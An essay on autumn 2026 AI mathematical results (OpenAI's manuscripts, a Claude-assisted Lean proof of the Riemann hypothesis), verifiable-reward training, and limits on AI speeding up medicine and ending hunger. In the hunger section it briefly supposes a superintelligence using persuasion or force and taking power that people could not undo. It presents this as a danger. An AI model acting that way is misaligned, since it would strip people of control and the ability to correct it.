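On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts in 372 families of related results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. It also revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found that seven seemed relevant and only one had a formal proof in Lean.

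Engadget reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians had confirmed the results, but IBTimes Australia reported that the group had not endorsed them. In late November, about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expected some serious errors.

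Several mathematicians suspected that the model had come up with some of the questions itself, because they were so specialised or went against what experts believed. Infobae reported that OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model chose some of its own problems, though only within a subject that people had given it.

The Riemann hypothesis concerns a function whose zeros determine how far the count of prime numbers strays from the usual estimate. Also on 20 November, Alpöge published a proof he had found with Claude, written as 17 million lines of Lean. He chose the general approach, and Claude supplied key steps that he admits he does not yet fully understand. The next day, the communities behind Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved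 the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that two of the programs they used to check it have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

Sutherland also checked all 175,187 files of the proof and found no extra assumptions, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reported that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. A computer can confirm that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but somebody still has to confirm that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis. The certification of 21 November covers the statement as well as the proof, so the Hindustan Times appears to have been mistaken when it wrote in late November that no outsider had reported confirming the statement.

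The Navier–Stokes results have had less outside checking. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* said that nobody outside the team had checked the November result. In December, Știrile ProTV's *Un matematician a rezolvat o problemă veche de 160 de ani*, relaying the BBC, said that people had not yet verified OpenAI's September proof with the same certainty as the Riemann proof.

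| Result | Announced | Proof in Lean | Checks by outsiders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Navier–Stokes, with an outside force | OpenAI, 8 September | Yes | Less certain than for Riemann |
| 372 families of results | OpenAI, 6 October | About 42 per cent of main results | Specialists, on some results |
| Navier–Stokes, with no outside force | Alpöge and Buckmaster, 20 November | Yes, but one numerical part still unreleased in late November | None reported by late November |
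| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge with Claude, 20 November | Yes | Lean and Mathlib communities, Sutherland, Rubinstein |

Mathematicians also want to know why a result is true. Tao (2026) ranked the November results by how well people had digested them and put the Riemann proof last, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Buzzard, who helped to verify the Riemann proof, told the Hindustan Times that mathematicians know it is correct but do not know what it is. By December, no journal had published a readable account of the proof, and the Clay institute had not decided whether to award its prize, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

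### What a proof checker adds to training

A verifiable reward is a training signal from an automatic check, such as a proof checker or a test suite. The model attempts a problem several times, the check passes or fails each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the ones that passed. For most proofs, the check costs almost nothing, takes seconds or minutes, and is very rarely wrong, so a developer can run it millions of times.

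In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published an early demonstration of training a model on problems whose answers a computer could check. DeepSeek did not first give the model examples of good reasoning to imitate. The model's score on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent.

Suppose a model passes a task with probability *p*, and each attempt earns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The average reward is *p*, and the variance, which measures how much the rewards differ from that average, is

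*p*(1 − *p*).

This comes to 0.25 when *p* is 50 per cent, but only about 0.01 when *p* is 99 per cent or 1 per cent. The variance matters because the model learns by comparing better attempts with worse ones. If it makes eight attempts, the chance of getting at least one pass and at least one fail is

1 − *p*⁸ − (1 − *p*)⁸.

If *p* is the chance that each attempt succeeds, the chance that eight attempts include both a success and a failure is 99 per cent when *p* is 50 per cent, and about 8 per cent when *p* is 99 or 1 per cent. Some training methods give rare successes extra weight, which changes how much the model learns from them. But if all eight attempts fail, there is no success to compare with the failures.

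Training of this kind therefore adds the most skill at the edge of what a model can already do. A famous conjecture is useless as a first exercise because every attempt will fail. Developers can start with easier problems and move to harder ones as *p* rises. Mathematics suits this approach very well because it has problems at every level, from school exercises to the Riemann hypothesis, and one checker can verify proofs for all of them.

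Schmidhuber's curious agent also concentrates on problems just beyond its ability, but because it is rewarded for learning. A verifiable reward is the same for passing an easy task as for passing a hard one. A model trying to maximise this reward would choose tasks it could pass 99 per cent of the time, and would learn almost nothing from them. The formula explains which tasks improve a model's skill, but does not imply that the model will want to work on hard problems.

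A proof checker is also useful after training, because an agent can discard thousands of flawed arguments and keep the one that passes. Nobody outside the companies can say how much the autumn's results owed to using checkers in training and how much to using them afterward. OpenAI did not name the model behind its manuscripts when it released them.

Yudkowsky, quoted in the AI newsletter thezvi, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". That would include a good deal of programming and AI research. People can test medicines too, but testing them takes much longer and gives less definite results. So even developers who cared only about patients might have seen their models succeed at mathematics first.

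### Why medicine gets its answers more slowly

Suppose a disease kills 10 per cent of patients within a year, and a new drug would reduce that to 8 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of evidence, researchers need about 3,200 patients in each of two groups. They then have to follow the last patient for a year before they know whether one drug seems to work against one disease. Ten thousand AI agents could design many drugs in that year, but they could not shorten the follow-up.

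Money explains less of the difference. In 2018, Thomas Moore and colleagues estimated that a typical trial supporting the approval of a new drug in the United States cost $19 million. Știrile ProTV reported an estimate that AI companies spend tens of millions of dollars on computing power for prestigious mathematical problems.

In "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei listed five things that limit what intelligence can achieve. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Sometimes the data do not exist, as in particle physics, where clever theories are easier to produce than new measurements. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a far better mind could not predict them much further ahead than we can. People add limits through laws, habits and the rules for trials. The fifth limit is the laws of physics, which no intelligence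 can break.

His forecast for biology is still about ten times the normal rate of progress. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, including six years of trials. A superintelligence that did all the other work instantly would still need six years, which is less than twice as fast. To deliver the drug in one year, it would have to shorten the trials too.

Amodei thinks better drugs would shorten trials, which are slow partly because some drugs barely work. In the example above, a trial of a drug that cut deaths from 10 per cent to 2 per cent would need only about 135 patients in each group instead of 3,200. In 2024, a strong effect also shortened an African trial of lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection that prevents HIV infection. None of the 2,134 young women who received it became infected, and the organisers ended the blinded comparison early. The trial still needed thousands of volunteers,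 because few people in any group catch HIV in a given year.

A superintelligence could also develop many drugs at once. If it started a hundred times as many programmes as people do now, patients might wait six years for the first new treatments and then get many at once. Finding enough volunteers for all the clinical trials would be difficult, though, especially for rare diseases.

In "The Myth of a Superhuman AI" (2017), Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, attacked the idea that intelligence alone produces progress, which he called "thinkism". He argued that no mind could work out how the human body ages just by reading everything scientists have published and thinking about it, because much of the information it needed would be missing. Somebody would have to do experiments, and these could go no faster than the processes in living tissue.

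Amodei also accepts that experiments are necessary. He differs from Kelly mainly in thinking that a better researcher would need far fewer. One of his examples is CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system that scientists had known about since the 1980s. They took about another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Some of that delay probably came from missing an insight that a superintelligence could have supplied. Kelly's argument is convincing against the idea that a superintelligence could cure ageing in an afternoon, but much less so against the idea that it could make research ten times faster.

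The Covid-19 vaccines give some support both to the view that trials limit the pace of medicine and to the view that greater intelligence would speed it up. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine in January 2020, two days after scientists published the virus's genome. The US regulator authorised it in December, after a trial with about 30,000 volunteers. Instant design would have saved only two days. But the design was so quick because researchers had already spent years studying related viruses and learning how to use messenger RNA, and greater intelligence might have shortened that work considerably.

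*Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reports that Wang's November post listed practical know-how, experimentation and "plumbing" among the things models still lack. Wang seems to use "plumbing" to mean infrastructure, such as the connections between a model and a laboratory's instruments and records. This is close to Kelly's position, but Wang expects the gaps to close and AI to accelerate biological research massively.

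### How AI-designed drugs have done in trials

Insilico Medicine used AI to design its drug rentosertib and to choose the protein it blocks. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. In June 2025, *Nature Medicine* published the results of a phase 2a trial of the drug with 71 patients. After 12 weeks, the 18 patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while the 17 on placebo could breathe out an average of 20 millilitres less.

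The result was encouraging, but the trial was very small and designed mainly to test safety. The plausible range for the average change in the placebo group, from a loss of 116 millilitres to a gain of 76, overlaps with the range for the treated patients. Twelve weeks is also too short to show whether the drug helps people live longer.

Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, has stronger evidence behind it. Nimbus Therapeutics developed it with software from the company Schrödinger that combines simulations of molecules with machine learning. Takeda, which now owns the drug, announced in December 2025 that zasocitinib had beaten placebo in two phase 3 trials with about 1,800 patients in total. After 16 weeks, more than half of those who took it had at least a 90 per cent improvement in their skin. Much of the design work relied on physics, however, so calling the drug AI-designed overstates AI's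 role. Doctors also already had effective treatments for psoriasis.

Other candidates have failed. Recursion used AI to analyse images of cells and concluded that an existing compound, REC-994, might treat abnormal clusters of blood vessels in the brain. In a phase 2 trial with 62 patients, the drug seemed safe and early scans showed a possible benefit. Longer follow-up did not confirm it, and the company dropped the programme in May 2025.

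Jayatunga and colleagues reviewed trials of AI-discovered drugs in 2024. They found that 80 to 90 per cent passed phase 1, which mainly tests safety, a higher rate than across the industry. Only about 40 per cent passed phase 2, the first serious test of whether a drug works, which is close to the usual rate. The samples were small, but the pattern fits the account of training. Chemists can test a molecule's basic properties in a laboratory within days, so AI systems have plenty of data to learn from. But researchers often discover only in a trial whether blocking a certain protein helps patients.

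Even an excellent drug or vaccine does not end a disease until people get it. Edward Jenner tested a smallpox vaccine in 1796, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Antibiotics have been able to cure tuberculosis since around 1950, yet it still killed about 1.2 million people in 2024. Tuberculosis patients need a diagnosis, months of pills and someone to make sure the supply does not run out.

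### Hunger where there is enough food

Farmers already produce enough food for everyone, nearly 3,000 calories per person per day. *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World 2025*, a report by five United Nations agencies, estimated that 673 million people were undernourished in 2024, or 8.2 per cent of the world's population. The share had fallen slightly since 2022 but was still rising in much of Africa, where more than one person in five went hungry. About 2.6 billion people worldwide could not afford a healthy diet.

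The UN agencies blame hunger on conflict, extreme weather and economic downturns, on top of long-standing poverty and inequality. The *Global Report on Food Crises 2025*, which covers the most urgent cases, counted 295 million people in acute hunger across 53 countries and territories in 2024. Conflict was the main cause for about 140 million of them. In 2025, the international body that classifies food crises confirmed famine in parts of Gaza and Sudan, both war zones.

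In 2020, the research project Ceres2030 estimated that ending hunger would take an extra $33 billion a year until 2030. The World Food Programme has more recently put the cost at $93 billion a year. Both sums are small compared with what governments spend on their armed forces. But money alone would not feed people in a city under siege, because the besieging force would also have to let food in.

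In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the Indian economist Amartya Sen argued that famines can happen where there is plenty of food, because some people lose the means to obtain it. He used the word "entitlements" for what a person can obtain through work, trade, farming or public support. A labourer whose daily wage buys three kilos of rice can feed a family. If the price triples and the wage stays the same, the labourer can buy only one kilo a day, even if the shops are as full as before.

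Sen's main example was the Bengal famine of 1943, which he estimated killed about three million people. By his figures, Bengal's food supply that year was only about 5 per cent below the average of the previous five years, and higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. Wartime spending had pushed up the price of rice far faster than rural wages. Some historians think he relied on poor crop statistics and underestimated how much a plant disease had damaged the harvest. Sen accepted that food production had fallen sharply before some other famines. His argument that famine can happen without such a fall is still strong, because in most famines some people starve while others nearby have enough to eat.

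### What a superintelligence could do about hunger

A superintelligence could probably develop crops that need less water and fertiliser. Cheaper food would let the same wage feed more people, but it would also reduce the income of small farmers, many of whom are hungry, unless they had much more to sell. Sen's argument suggests a larger danger. If machines made food very cheap but also took over the work that poor people do, the price of rice could halve while a labourer's wage fell to nothing, and the labourer would starve without some other way to get food, even though there was more of it than ever.

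Better logistics would help as well. In Togo in 2020, researchers and the government used machine learning on satellite images and mobile phone records to decide who should receive emergency cash. Aiken and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2022 that this method reduced the number of poor people wrongly excluded by 4 to 21 per cent, compared with the geographical methods the government was considering. A superintelligence might choose recipients much more accurately, but people would still have to fund the payments.

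Political obstacles are harder. A superintelligence might persuade rich countries to pay, or find terms on which two armies would let grain through. If persuasion failed, it might be able to get the grain through by force. But a system that could persuade any government to feed its people could probably persuade it to do other things, and one that could overpower an army could rule the country. The abilities that would do the most to end famine are therefore among the most dangerous to give a system whose goals nobody can verify.

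Sen later observed that no substantial famine had ever occurred in a functioning democracy with a relatively free press. Newspapers report that people are starving, and a government that wants to win the next election has to respond. In China's famine of 1959 to 1961, officials exaggerated the harvests, no free newspaper contradicted them, and tens of millions of people died. A superintelligence with satellites would not need to rely on officials' reports. But if it took power to feed people and later stopped feeding them, they could not vote it out.

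### Whether it could remove the limits itself

People who expect more from superintelligence reply that these limits apply to us because we are not clever enough to get round them. They think a capable enough system could build robots to do the physical work, run simulations in place of slow experiments, and design institutions that spend money better. Amodei, more moderately, expects these limits to hold AI back at first, but expects AI to get round most of them over time.

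Robots would eventually solve much of the labour problem, since a machine can carry a cold box to a village as well as a nurse can, but somebody has to build them first. If there were a million suitable robots and their number doubled every year, there would be about a billion after ten years. A superintelligence might make the doubling time much shorter, but it would have to start with the mines, factories and power stations that people already have.

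Simulation has already replaced some experiments. The AI system AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. It learned from about 170,000 structures that scientists had worked out by experiment over roughly fifty years. Nobody has comparable data on how the whole human body responds to new drugs, so a superintelligence would probably have to collect a lot of it before it could reliably simulate a clinical trial.

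A superintelligence might need less data than people expect. Yudkowsky argued in "That Alien Message" (2008) that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. But considering a hypothesis is much easier than knowing it is true. If two theories of a disease fit all the existing data and imply different treatments, thinking about those data won't show which treatment works. A better mind could still find the single experiment that would distinguish the theories, which might save years.

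People can also change their institutions when they want to. During the pandemic, governments paid companies to manufacture vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked, and researchers overlapped stages of testing that they normally run one after another. Those decisions depended more on money and a shared emergency than on new ideas. Distribution changed less, and by the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of any Covid-19 vaccine.

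Experts have underestimated AI before. In October 2026, Tao speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in about 2050, and it came within weeks. According to Understanding AI, professional forecasters had given a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another of the Clay institute's problems by the end of the year. Forecasts about medicine could be just as wrong, but those experts misjudged how soon a machine could do the thinking, which was nearly all that the proof required. Developing a cure for Alzheimer's disease would also require testing it in patients for long enough to see whether they stop getting worse.

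The optimistic reply is therefore more persuasive about the long run than about the first few years. A superintelligence that controlled its own factories and laboratories could probably overcome most of the limits on Amodei's list, though not the laws of physics. Until then, it would depend on people for materials, trial volunteers and permission. Hungry people would still need those who already had food to share it.
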